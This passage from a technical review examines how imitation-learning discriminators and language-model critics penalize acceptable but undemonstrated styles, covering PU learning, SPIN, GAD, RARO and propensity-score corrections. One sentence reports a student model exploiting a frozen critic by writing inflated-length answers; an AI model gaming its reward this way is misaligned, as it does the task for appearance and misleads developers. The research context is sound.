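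The false-instruction method creates reliable negative examples without using the true reward. If the program walks to a yellow key in an episode, it has very probably failed at "go to the red ball", so an engineer can pair the episode with that instruction and label the pair negative. The version in the table also rewards the policy through a second discriminator, which learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

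Whether this protects an undemonstrated style depends on whose episodes are paired with false instructions. If they are the policy's episodes, every negative example shows the policy's style and every positive example shows the expert's, so the discriminator can still penalize B by recognizing how the policy behaves. If they are the expert's episodes, the same behavior appears in both positive and negative examples, so the discriminator cannot use style to tell them apart.

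Żołna and colleagues tried both. Using the policy's episodes tended to work better, with 99.3% success against 96.7% on the full set of pick-up demonstrations. They suggest that a discriminator trained only on expert episodes is less accurate on the policy's episodes, and that the policy can exploit this. Removing the style clue this way therefore has a drawback, because the discriminator is trained only on the expert's style.

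Żołna, Reed and colleagues took a different approach with their method, TRAIL. Engineers choose a set of observations from the demonstrations and another from the rollouts that differ only in irrelevant features. The researchers used the first ten frames of each episode, before the robot has done anything purposeful. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames with at least 50% accuracy, training reverses the discriminator's objective on them, so that it unlearns the features it was using to tell them apart.

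TRAIL reached expert level on four manipulation tasks on which ordinary GAIL failed. With the irrelevant blocks in view, it earned about 180 out of 200 points, compared with about 30 for GAIL with early stopping. TRAIL also still worked when the researchers changed the gripper's color between the demonstrations and the rollouts.

These experiments tested differences in irrelevant scenery, and the method would have trouble with differences in style. The opening frames of a delivery show the lighting, the furniture and the color of the robot's hand, but not whether the robot will hand over the cup or set it on the table. To make the discriminator ignore that difference, engineers would need matching sets of acceptable deliveries in both styles, so they would have to know beforehand that setting the cup on the table is acceptable. Longer openings would not solve the problem, since TRAIL's performance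 gradually declined with more than 20 frames, presumably because later frames contain behavior that the discriminator should evaluate.

The early-stopping safeguard has a similar limit. It ends a training episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps, so that few successes enter the negative examples. This works for successes that already score high, but a delivery by B would probably score too low to trigger the rule and would stay among the negatives.

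### Treating rollouts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil train the classifier to tell success from failure. They write in their abstract that the method improves on GAIL "without any additional assumptions", but they assume SCAR in their formal setup, where the demonstrations follow the same distribution as the positives in the unlabeled data.

Their training objective is the non-negative PU risk, with the demonstrations as positives:

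α E_demo[L⁺] + max(−β, E_rollout[L⁻] − α E_demo[L⁻]),

where β is a small allowance for noise in the batches of training data. When the paper rewrites this formula with logarithms, it appears to swap the demonstrations and the rollouts inside the maximum, so anyone implementing the method should start from the general form above.

Xu and Denil trained expert policies on the true rewards for three simulated tasks. They recorded 50 demonstrations of walking, 50 of lifting a toy banana, and 200 of stacking cubes. Every method nearly matched the expert at walking. At lifting, the non-negative PU method learned faster than a heavily regularized GAIL and came close to the expert. At stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the PU method ended up performing much better than GAIL, though below the best possible performance.

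They also tested the lifting classifiers on new expert demonstrations and on recorded failures. GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of the new demonstrations as training went on, while the PU classifier accepted all of them, and both rejected the failures. This is good evidence that PU learning reduces overfitting. But the test included no successful lifts that used a different method from the expert's, so a classifier that accepted only the expert's method would also have passed.

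The share of rollouts that the PU classifier accepted rose during training until it roughly equaled α, which Xu and Denil regard as correct. This match is weak evidence, because they had set α to 0.5 and the objective pushes the classifier toward accepting that share. The classifier labeled every rollout a failure when α was too low and a success when α was too high. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the objective influences how many rollouts count as positive, but that which ones do depends on the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others. When the demonstrations mostly show A, a network will probably reach the required share by accepting A before it accepts any B.

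In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) compared PU learning with TRAIL in a method called ORIL. ORIL learns a reward from stored episodes, uses it to score all of them, and trains a policy on the scored episodes without running the robot again. For each of four manipulation tasks they had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They gave every successful episode a 1-in-16 chance of becoming a demonstration and left the rest unlabeled.

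The propensity score was therefore 1/16 for every success, so SCAR held by design. On a sliding task, the policy scored 214 with PU learning, 224 with TRAIL and 173 with neither. On a banana-stacking task, it scored 257 with PU learning, 178 with TRAIL and 232 with neither. Training on the true reward gave 312 on sliding and 300 on stacking. PU learning helped on both tasks even though the researchers had set α to 0.5, about twice the actual share of successful episodes, while TRAIL lowered the score on stacking. The experiment fairly compares remedies for mislabeling, but it can't show how PU learning performs when experts favor one style.

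Some of the gains attributed to PU methods may also come from other parts of the system. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) presents TAILO, which differs from ORIL in its PU technique, its reward formula and how it turns scores into a policy. All three changes improved performance, but the PU technique contributed the least and the change in how scores become a policy contributed the most.

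TAILO's PU technique is also risky when demonstrations are biased. It trains a preliminary PU classifier, marks the lowest-scoring 80% of the unlabeled trajectories as "safe" negatives, and trains the final classifier against those. This is sensible when most of the data are random movement, as they were in Yan and colleagues' main experiments. In the care home, where the rollouts are 30% A, 30% B and 40% C, the lowest 80% would include every B. A cutoff of 40% would catch only C, but the care home would need to know α to choose it.

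### When the demonstrations differ from the successes

In a few experiments, the demonstrations did differ systematically from the policy's successes. Xu and Denil changed the shapes of some irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the robot's own environment, so that a discriminator could easily tell the two apart. PU learning still outperformed GAIL. But the object shapes were the same in successful and failed rollouts, so they could not help the classifier distinguish rollouts it should accept from those it should reject. Differences in style can affect which rollouts the classifier accepts, because they separate one group of successes from another.

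Yan and colleagues removed most of the steps from their demonstrations. In one version they kept only the first step and the last 100 of a 1,000-step run. This looks like a severe violation of SCAR, since 90% of the expert's steps had no chance of selection, yet TAILO often did about as well as with the complete run. The remaining steps probably showed most of what the missing ones did, because the simulated robots were walking or running and their recorded positions roughly repeat with every stride.

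In another of their tests, a robot arm had to complete four kitchen chores, but the demonstration came from a different sequence of chores. None of the methods exceeded a normalized score of 60, because the demonstration was expert for only the first two of the four chores. Since part of the demonstration was for the wrong task, the result provides little evidence about alternative ways of doing the right one.

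Yan and colleagues' experiment with mismatched bodies comes closest to testing style. They took demonstrations from a four-legged robot with one disabled leg, or from a cheetah-like robot with a shortened torso, and trained policies for the normal versions. The unlabeled data combined 200 expert runs by the normal robot with a million steps of random movement. The score rewarded forward movement with any gait, and TAILO beat every baseline. For this experiment, they kept the PU objective in the final stage of training because it makes the classifier more likely to identify expert behavior in the unlabeled data as expert.

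This is encouraging, since a classifier trained on one gait evidently recognized a different good one. But the task was easier than the care home's because the only alternative to the normal gait was random movement. The classifier just had to detect that a normal run resembles a limping run more than it resembles flailing. The experiment didn't test whether it would score two good gaits equally, or score an unfamiliar good gait above a bad one that looked like the demonstrations.

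### Demonstrations of mixed quality

In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) studied data sets in which some demonstrations are poor. They reversed the usual roles, treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture and the policy's behavior as the known class. On three simulated walking tasks with two kinds of flawed demonstrations, their method outperformed GAIL, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. They also tested PU-GAIL, which treats rollouts as unlabeled, and found that it performed about as well as plain GAIL or worse, because it still accepted every demonstration as a positive.

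Their method does not help with underrepresented styles either. They prove that its objective is optimized only when the policy matches the demonstrations as a whole, so it would still train the care home's robot to reduce B to 5% of its deliveries.

*PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses demonstrators who often repeat a poor action. The method uses a confidence score r, the probability that a demonstration is optimal. People supply r for a fraction of the data, and a classifier predicts it for the rest. In the paper's example, a good action has a confidence of 0.8, and a poor one has a confidence of 0.2 but is five times as common. An earlier method, 2IWIL, weights each action by its confidence times its frequency, so the poor action gets a weight of 1.0 and the good one gets 0.8.

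PN-GAIL counts each demonstration partly as a positive example, with weight r, and partly as a negative one, with weight 1 − r. Its rollouts are still negatives. With f_labeled for the frequency of a behavior in the demonstrations and f for its frequency in the rollouts, the reward from the best discriminator is

log[(f_labeled + f) / ((1 − r) f_labeled + f)].

If the policy currently takes the two actions equally often, the good one gets a reward of 0.22 and the poor one 0.13. Under 2IWIL, the good one would get 0.64 and the poor one 0.75, which is the wrong order.

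Liu and colleagues tested PN-GAIL on a pendulum task with four times as many demonstrations from a mediocre policy as from an optimal one. Its average return was −466, compared with −582 for the best of the ranking-based and other methods tested and −117 for the optimal policy. On a four-legged walking task with ten mediocre demonstrations for every optimal one, its return was 2,960, compared with 2,337 for the next-best method and 4,272 for the optimal policy, though the results varied widely between runs.

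PN-GAIL therefore corrects a sample in which poor behavior is too common, but it can't correct one in which good behavior is too rare. If every demonstration is fully acceptable, r is 1 and the formula becomes log[(f_labeled + f)/f], which is GAIL's reward. The care home's robot would get 1.43 for A and 0.15 for B, as before.

### A direct test of selection bias

None of these experiments demonstrates only one of two acceptable styles and compares the rewards they receive. The care home's figures suggest what such a comparison might find. If its demonstrations were half A and half B, like its acceptable rollouts, the ordinary discriminator would score both styles at 0.63, and PU learning with the correct α would give both a 100% chance of being acceptable. With the real demonstrations, B's score is 0.14 and its PU estimate is 10%. Changing which deliveries the carers demonstrate therefore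 affects B much more than changing how the rollouts are labeled.

Researchers could test this with a small change to ORIL's data. They could sort the successful episodes of a task by a feature that people agree is irrelevant, such as whether the arm approaches a block from the left or the right. They would then prepare two sets of demonstrations of equal size, one drawn at random from all the successes and one in which the arm approaches from the left in 95% of episodes. They would train an ordinary discriminator and a PU classifier on each set, giving the PU classifier the true α so that errors in estimating it could not affect the result.

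The researchers would mainly measure the reward for new successes from the left, new successes from the right, and failures. If left and right successes received different rewards only with the second set, the difference would be the effect of selection. Failures from the left would be especially important to check, because a biased reward might be higher for them than for successes from the right. The researchers could also lower the right-hand share in stages from 5% to zero, where the positivity condition fails and the classifier can only extrapolate.

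They could not rely on the success rate, the usual measure in this field, because a policy that always approaches from the left can score 100%. That policy would have trouble when something blocked the left side, just as a robot trained out of using the table has trouble when a resident's hands are full.

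## Language models trained against reference answers

A question can have thousands of acceptable answers, but a training set usually contains only one, the reference answer. Several methods treat the reference as good and anything the model writes as worse. This scheme resembles GAIL's, and the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version of it for language models.

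Suppose a puzzle asks for a way to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6. The reference answer is 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), and the model writes 3 × (6 + 4 − 2). Both are correct, but training the model to prefer the reference answer treats its own solution as worse, so that solution is a false negative.

### What a pairwise contrast rewards

A discriminator for text, often called a critic, usually compares two answers to the same prompt (the text given to the model). It gives each answer y a score D(y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the scores into a probability that y is the reference and y′ is not:

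1 / (1 + exp(D(y′) − D(y))).

Suppose a company trains a model on arithmetic problems. Answer A is correct and sets out its steps under numbered headings, answer B is correct and takes a single line, and answer C is wrong. As in the example of the care home with narrow chair arms, 95% of the reference answers are A and 5% are B, while the model writes A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40%. For simplicity, assume these percentages are the same for every problem.

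In 60% of the pairs, the losing answer is correct. Reference answer A beats model answer B in 28.5% of pairs (0.95 × 0.30), while reference answer B beats model answer A in only 1.5%. This ratio is 19 to 1, so the critic that best fits the pairs scores A above B by log 19, or 2.94. The ordinary discriminator's log ratio separated A and B by the same amount in the care home case, so comparing answers in pairs does not reduce selection bias.

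### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training to reproduce the references. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model, pₜ, writes an answer y′ to every prompt x that has a reference y.
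2. An algorithm trains a new model p to minimize the average of log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = λ log[p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)] − λ log[p(y′|x)/pₜ(y′|x)].
3. The new model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The loss falls as z rises, so training makes the reference more probable under the new model and its predecessor's answer less probable. SPIN needs no separate critic because λ log[p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)] serves as an implicit reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a similar loss on pairs of answers that a person or a stronger model has ranked. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) likens SPIN to a version of DPO in which the supervised data are always preferred. SPIN ranks the answers by source alone, without anyone comparing them.

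SPIN makes no correction for selection, and its theory shows the consequence. If the model is flexible enough, the best new model after each round is

pₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ pₜ(y|x) × [p_data(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)]^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution of the references. The model therefore gives an answer less often whenever it currently gives it more often than the references do, whether or not the answer is correct. With λ set to 2, the share of B in the arithmetic example would fall from 30% to 19% in the first round, then to 10% and 7%, on its way to 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only when the model matches the references, and they acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on its performance.

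SPIN still helped in experiments, presumably because the model's own answers were often worse than the references. With 50,000 prompts, it raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while further supervised training gained no more than 1%. In one example, a user asked how commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer said that it had no current data but that buses had historically been the most popular. The original model gave exact percentages, including 55% by car, which it may have invented. After one round of SPIN, the model gave no percentages. This is an improvement if the figures were false, but the training loss would have been the same if they had come from a census.

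Chen and colleagues describe the references as human, but they used a data set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Any fixed habit of those models counts as a single choice, as with the answers from GPT-5.1.

Later work on SPIN has focused on its stability. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes that optimization becomes unstable when the model's answer is identical to the reference. The two terms in z then cancel, and the pair carries no information. *SPACE* (2025) addresses the instability by treating reference and model answers separately in the loss. Neither method is designed to account for acceptable answers missing from the references.

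### Critics that learn alongside the model

Other methods train an explicit critic and keep updating it as the model changes, as GAIL does. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Its method, GAD, uses GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts as positives. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the critic learns to score all eight below the teacher's. GAD does not correct for selection. On a test scored by GPT-4o, the largest student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

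The critic has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments that models process), while the teacher's answers averaged 329. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stabilizes the critic further by also training it on the student's past answers. These are labeled negative because the student wrote them, so any correct ones are additional false negatives.

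*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method for teaching a language model to reason without a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. RARO uses a critic, also a language model, which sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question. After reasoning about them, the critic picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a reward when the critic picks the model's answer, and a smaller one for a tie. The critic doesn't see the reasoning behind either answer, so the model can reach an answer in its own way.

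The tie option protects some correct answers. In the best setting on a set of math problems, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. It therefore does best to declare a tie when it can't tell the answers apart, and to pick one only when it is more than 55% sure. But if a one-line answer lets it identify the expert's answer with 90% confidence, picking the expert's answer yields an average reward of 0.9, even if both answers are correct. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, but each figure has an uncertainty of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

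RARO did much better than a cruder contrastive method. The table shows percent accuracy on the math problems for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Repeated DPO, expert always preferred | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
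| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The repeated DPO started from the fine-tuned model and made it worse at every size. The largest fine-tuned model solved 42% of the test problems, so perhaps four in ten of the answers that the first round of DPO rejected were correct. Such false negatives could explain the decline, but Cai and colleagues did not isolate the cause. On poetry, the same procedure raised the 3B model's score from 57.4 to 69.8.

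RARO also shows that a critic trained to identify the source of an answer can learn much about correctness. On puzzles like making 24, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for training with a verifier and 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Many of these puzzles have several solutions, so a critic that rejected every solution but the expert's would probably have done much worse.

### How easily a critic can detect the source

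A critic could sometimes identify the source of an answer from a single feature. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) examined 200 answers from each of several models. Every Llama-3.3-70B answer had numbered "Step" headings, about seven per answer, and 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers included the phrase "Let's solve this step by step". If Llama wrote the references and the student never used such headings, a critic could distinguish their answers perfectly without using the mathematics.

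Subtler differences between student and teacher models can also persist after training. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, fine-tuned small students on a teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts, then trained classifiers to tell teacher from student. For one pair of models, fine-tuning lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. For another pair, one of the two classifiers did no better than chance after fine-tuning. When a language model judged pairs of answers, the remaining differences were concentrated in prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or other disturbances, and technical questions. Hasan did not control for correctness, so some of the detected differences may have been students' mistakes.

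In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) measured the harm more directly. They argue that counting all expert solutions as positive and all model solutions as negative teaches a critic to recognize style. On a set of school math problems, a critic trained this way scored a correct solution above an incorrect one in only 62% of comparisons. A small model trained with this critic's scores as reward solved 31% of the problems.

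They then moved the model's solutions to the positives whenever the final answer matched the expert's. The share of comparisons won by the correct solution rose to 77%, and the trained model solved 56% of the problems. They also added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negatives, so that the expert's style appeared in both the positives and the negatives. When the errors were corrupted arithmetic symbols, the correct solution won 85% of comparisons, but the model's accuracy stayed at 56%. Across all the changes, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while the correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

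Matching final answers corrects for selection of method and style, much as oracle filtering did in BabyAI, because A and B would both be positives in the arithmetic example. But it requires final answers that a program can compare, so it would not help with an essay. It also accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. On school math problems, the expert's final answer is correct, so matching it is in effect a check of correctness, even though Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as verifier-free.

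### When the developer wants the style

A developer may have good reason to reward some of the features that distinguish the references. Hasan gives the example of a medical assistant that keeps the teacher's main answer but drops its cautionary language. The developer would want a critic to penalize that omission. A company may also want every answer in its house format, in which case even a correct answer in another format is unacceptable to that company. Ye and colleagues consider it an advantage of GAD that the student learns the teacher's overall style while copying fewer of its exact phrases than a student trained by supervised fine-tuning.

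This defense covers only the features the developer wants. A critic that learns from sources may penalize an answer both for a missing warning and for a missing heading, and the data do not show which matters. Some developers therefore use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, which a one-line answer could satisfy as well as a long one. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyzes this approach with several teacher answers per prompt. Several answers can reveal variation that a single reference hides, but a habit that appears in all the teacher's answers could still become a criterion.

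### Several answers to one prompt

GAD, RARO and the method of Fanconi and colleagues all train the model with versions of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. A penalty that applies equally to all the answers in a group therefore cancels out. For example, the absence of the teacher's headings has no effect on training if every answer lacks them.

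The penalty does not cancel when a group mixes styles. In the arithmetic example, the log-ratio scores are 1.15 for A and −1.79 for B. Suppose the score for C is capped at −5. In a group of four B and four C, B scores above the average of −3.40, so training makes B more frequent. In a group of three A, three B and two C, B scores below the average of −1.49, so training makes B less frequent even though it is correct.

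Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a trivial preference. If a group contains four A and four B, every A gets +1 and every B gets −1, whether the original gap was 2.94 or 0.02.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average student score, GAD's critic has the lowest loss when it gives all the student's answers the same score. Its training therefore does nothing to preserve differences in quality between them. In one GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread, so noise could easily change the ranking within those groups.

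Cui and colleagues' remedy trains the critic to spread each group's scores into a bell shape with a standard deviation of about 1. It improved the students' results, but it may be risky for alternative styles. After the change, the spread was small only in groups whose eight answers were all identical. In every other group, it was at least 81% of the overall spread. If eight different answers are all correct, that spread must come from something other than correctness, and style is an obvious candidate. RARO's tie option works in the opposite direction by letting the critic treat two different answers as equal.

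### Loss of variety

There is less evidence on whether this kind of training makes a model's answers less varied. Ye and colleagues tested this on toy data, where the teacher's distribution over ten outputs had several peaks and the student could represent only a single bell curve. The student trained by supervised fine-tuning spread its probability across all ten outputs, while the GAD student concentrated on peaks it could represent. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a small model may do better to learn a few of the teacher's behaviors well. But it also means that the student drops some acceptable alternatives that the teacher demonstrated, in addition to those that no reference contained. A more capable student, able to represent several peaks, might keep more of them.

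Low variety could come from supervised fine-tuning as well as from critics. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* identifies poor diversity as a limitation of supervised fine-tuning, which SPIN and GAD both use before contrastive training. An experiment would therefore need to measure variety before and after each stage. It would also need to count different correct methods separately from different wordings.

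### Explicit positive-unlabeled methods

A few projects treat feedback for language models as a PU problem and rely on SCAR. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses the PU risk to adapt a model to individual users. It assumes that the positives are drawn from the distribution of everything the user would like. This assumption would fail for a user who approves of short and long answers equally but mostly clicks "like" on long ones.

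Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, both make and test the assumption. They train models to write chest X-ray reports, using doctors' past reports as references. When at least one of two radiologists saw a condition, the original report did not mention it in 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs, 38% of cases of collapsed lung tissue and 44% of cases of an enlarged heart. Ordinary training would penalize a model for correctly mentioning such a finding, because the reference omits it.

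The PU-DPO method edits each draft report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. If the reference report mentions the finding, PU-DPO treats the X-ray as a positive example of it. If not, ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the version that omits it, but PU-DPO treats the X-ray as unlabeled and uses the PU risk, with DPO's loss as the penalty. PU-DPO assumes SCAR separately for each subtype of a condition, such as a small amount of fluid on the left side, so the chance of a mention can differ between subtypes but not between patients with the same subtype.

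In one experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted 10% to 30% of the mentions at random, so SCAR held by design, and gave PU-DPO the true α of 0.5. With 30% deleted, the PU-DPO model still reported about 76% of the findings that were present, while the share reported by the ordinary DPO model fell steadily as deletions increased.

The results on real omissions were mixed. Kobayashi and colleagues had the majority verdict of five radiologists for 500 X-rays, so they could compare the findings that doctors had mentioned with those the doctors had omitted. They detected no difference for fluid or collapsed tissue, but the two groups differed significantly for enlarged hearts, so SCAR was false. For that condition, PU-DPO recovered no more of the omitted findings than ordinary DPO did. The sample was small, but the bias has a plausible cause. Doctors in intensive care often order an X-ray to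 check the position of a tube or other device, and a report written for that purpose may not mention a mildly enlarged heart.

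## Correcting the bias by modeling what gets demonstrated

Suppose radiologists mention an enlarged heart half as often when they are checking the position of a tube. A statistician who knew this could correct for it by counting each of those mentions twice. Bekker and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for correcting biased labels. The correction requires the propensity score e(x), the chance that a positive example with features x gets a label, and estimating that chance is most of the difficulty.

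### Counting one demonstration as several

On average, a labeled example with propensity score e stands for 1/e positives. One of them has the label, and the other 1/e − 1 are somewhere in the unlabeled data, where a naive count treats them as negatives. The correction adds them as positives and cancels them as negatives. When the care home's supervisor marks a B delivery, which has a score of 0.05, it therefore counts as 20 positives and −19 negatives. In general, a labeled example counts as 1/e positives and 1 − 1/e negatives, and an unlabeled example counts as one negative. With L⁺ and L⁻ again as the penalties on a positive and a negative, the estimated risk over n examples is

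R̂ = (1/n) × [sum over labeled of ((1/e) L⁺ + (1 − 1/e) L⁻) + sum over unlabeled of L⁻].

To see that this is right on average, take a single positive example. With probability e it has a label and adds the first expression. Otherwise it adds L⁻. Its average contribution is

e × [(1/e) L⁺ + (1 − 1/e) L⁻] + (1 − e) L⁻ = L⁺ + (e − 1) L⁻ + (1 − e) L⁻ = L⁺,

which is the correct penalty for a positive. A negative never has a label, so it always adds L⁻, which is also correct. The estimate is therefore unbiased: averaged over all the ways the labels could have fallen, it equals the true risk.

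In the supervisor's original recordings, the 200 marked A deliveries count as 400 positives, the 20 marked B deliveries as 400, and the 50 marked C deliveries as 100. These are the numbers of acceptable deliveries. The table compares two classifiers on those recordings, with a penalty of 1 for each mistake.

| Classifier accepts | True error | Estimate assuming SCAR, c = 0.3 | Propensity-weighted estimate |
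|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| A and C | 50% | −17% | 50% |

Under SCAR, the classifier that rejects every cup on a table looks far better than the one that accepts them, but the propensity scores correct this ranking.

If the engineer has only an estimate ê of the propensity score, the true risk minus the average estimate is

(1/n) × sum over positives of (1 − e/ê)(L⁺ − L⁻).

Errors in ê therefore matter only for positives. If the care home believed the supervisor marks one in ten acceptable B deliveries instead of one in twenty, it would count 200 acceptable B deliveries instead of 400, and the estimated error of the better classifier would rise from 10% to 30%. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimates of e to do more damage than overestimates. One reason is that e/ê has no upper limit when ê is too small, but can't fall below zero when ê is too large.

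### Demonstrations and rollouts

When demonstrations and rollouts are separate samples, only the ratios between propensity scores matter. Each demonstration's weight is the share of acceptable rollouts that show its behavior, divided by the share of demonstrations that show it. In the care home with narrow chair arms, behaviors A and B each make up half of the acceptable rollouts, while the demonstrations are 95% A and 5% B. A's weight is therefore 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and B's is 0.50/0.05, or 10.

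The weighted demonstrations are half A and half B, like the acceptable rollouts, so PU learning with the correct α gives both behaviors a probability of 1. An ordinary discriminator would also score them equally, without needing α.

The correction needs a lot of data. A set of 20 demonstrations contains no B with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and no weight can restore a behavior that is absent from the sample. If the set contains one B, that recording has a weight of 10, as much as the 19 A recordings together. If it contains two, the estimated probability that B is acceptable is 2. The estimate is right on average only because impossible values like this offset the zeros from sets with no B. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 demonstrations with these weights are equivalent to about 190 evenly chosen ones.

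The weights also magnify anything else peculiar to the few B recordings. If the only carer who uses the table is left-handed, a tenfold weight on those recordings may train the classifier to accept only left-handed deliveries to the table.

The limit that Bekker and colleagues give on the random error is too small, because the proof assumes that no example can change the total by more than the ordinary penalty. Marking a B delivery can change it by 20 times that. For 1,000 deliveries, the limit would put the estimate within 4.3 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. But for the classifier that accepts A and B, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of 9 points, so it would be off by more than 4.3 points more often than not.

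### Why the data cannot supply both factors

As before, the probability that an example with features x is labeled is e(x) times the probability that it is positive, and the data determine only that product.

Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many pairs fit equally well. One sets e to 1 everywhere, which makes every unlabeled example negative. They prove that an unrestricted propensity score remains undetermined even under several standard assumptions about the classes, including irreducibility. More data would improve the estimate of the product but would not separate its factors.

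Bekker and Davis propose letting e depend on fewer features than the class does. This is plausible when the person who chose the labels never saw some of the features or couldn't interpret them, as with raw sensor readings. The engineer has to specify in advance which features e depends on.

If those features take only a few values, the engineer can split the data into strata, one for each combination of values. Within a stratum, every positive has the same chance of being labeled, so SCAR holds there and methods that assume it apply. Those methods still need a way to determine the label frequency, usually an assumption that some examples in the stratum are certainly positive. Bekker and Davis give the example of classifying web pages as commercial or not, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial regardless of which tags the labeler saw.

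The supervisor preferred clips that show the carer and the resident close together, so distance is the natural selection feature. A and C fall into the near stratum. A has the highest marking rate there, 0.50, so e is 0.50, and C's rate of 0.25 implies that half of the C deliveries are acceptable. The far stratum contains only B, with a rate of 0.05. If some B deliveries are certainly acceptable, e is 0.05 there and all of them are acceptable. These probabilities are all correct, but the result for B depends entirely on assuming that some B deliveries are certain to be acceptable. If most of the tables wobbled and the supervisor marked every safe B delivery, the same calculation would wrongly count all B deliveries as acceptable.

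Strata become impractical as the number of selection features grows. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 strata, and a continuous feature can't be split this way without rounding. Learning within each stratum also uses only part of the data. Bekker and Davis tested this on 12 tasks of telling apart newsgroup posts on different subjects. Three words determined the chance of a label, so there were eight strata. The table gives the range of F1 scores, which combine the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

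| Method | F1 over the 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Training on all the true classes | 0.67–0.89 |
| Correction with the true propensity scores | 0.63–0.82 |
| Correction with estimated scores (SAR-EM) | 0.64–0.80 |
| One model assuming SCAR | 0.56–0.66 |
| A separate SCAR model for each stratum | 0.36–0.43 |

Separate models did much worse than ignoring the bias, even though their assumption about selection was correct.

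### Fitting two models in turn

SAR-EM avoids splitting the data. It uses expectation-maximization, a general procedure for fitting models when some values are hidden, to fit a classifier and a propensity model together. In the version by Bekker and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Train a starting classifier that treats the unlabeled examples as negatives, and use its output to start the propensity model.
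2. For each unlabeled example, calculate the probability that it is positive given that it has no label. If the classifier's probability is p and the propensity model's score is e, this is p(1 − e)/(1 − pe).
3. Retrain the classifier, with each unlabeled example counted partly as a positive and partly as a negative according to that probability. Labeled examples count as full positives.
4. Retrain the propensity model to predict which examples have labels, using only the selection features and giving each example a weight equal to its probability of being positive.
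5. Repeat from the second step until the fit and the propensity scores settle.

The second step corrects the bias. If an unlabeled example has p at 0.8 and positives of its kind get a label 95% of the time, the missing label is strong evidence against it, and its probability of being positive falls to 0.17. If they get a label only 5% of the time, the missing label is weak evidence, and the probability drops only to 0.79.

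Because a propensity score of 1 fits the data perfectly, the procedure can drift toward treating every unlabeled example as a negative. Bekker and Davis's version discourages this by multiplying the propensity scores by 0.9 in every round. Bekker and colleagues advise a final round of training with the propensity-weighted risk when the classes overlap, because SAR-EM may not produce the best classifier for the propensity scores it estimates.

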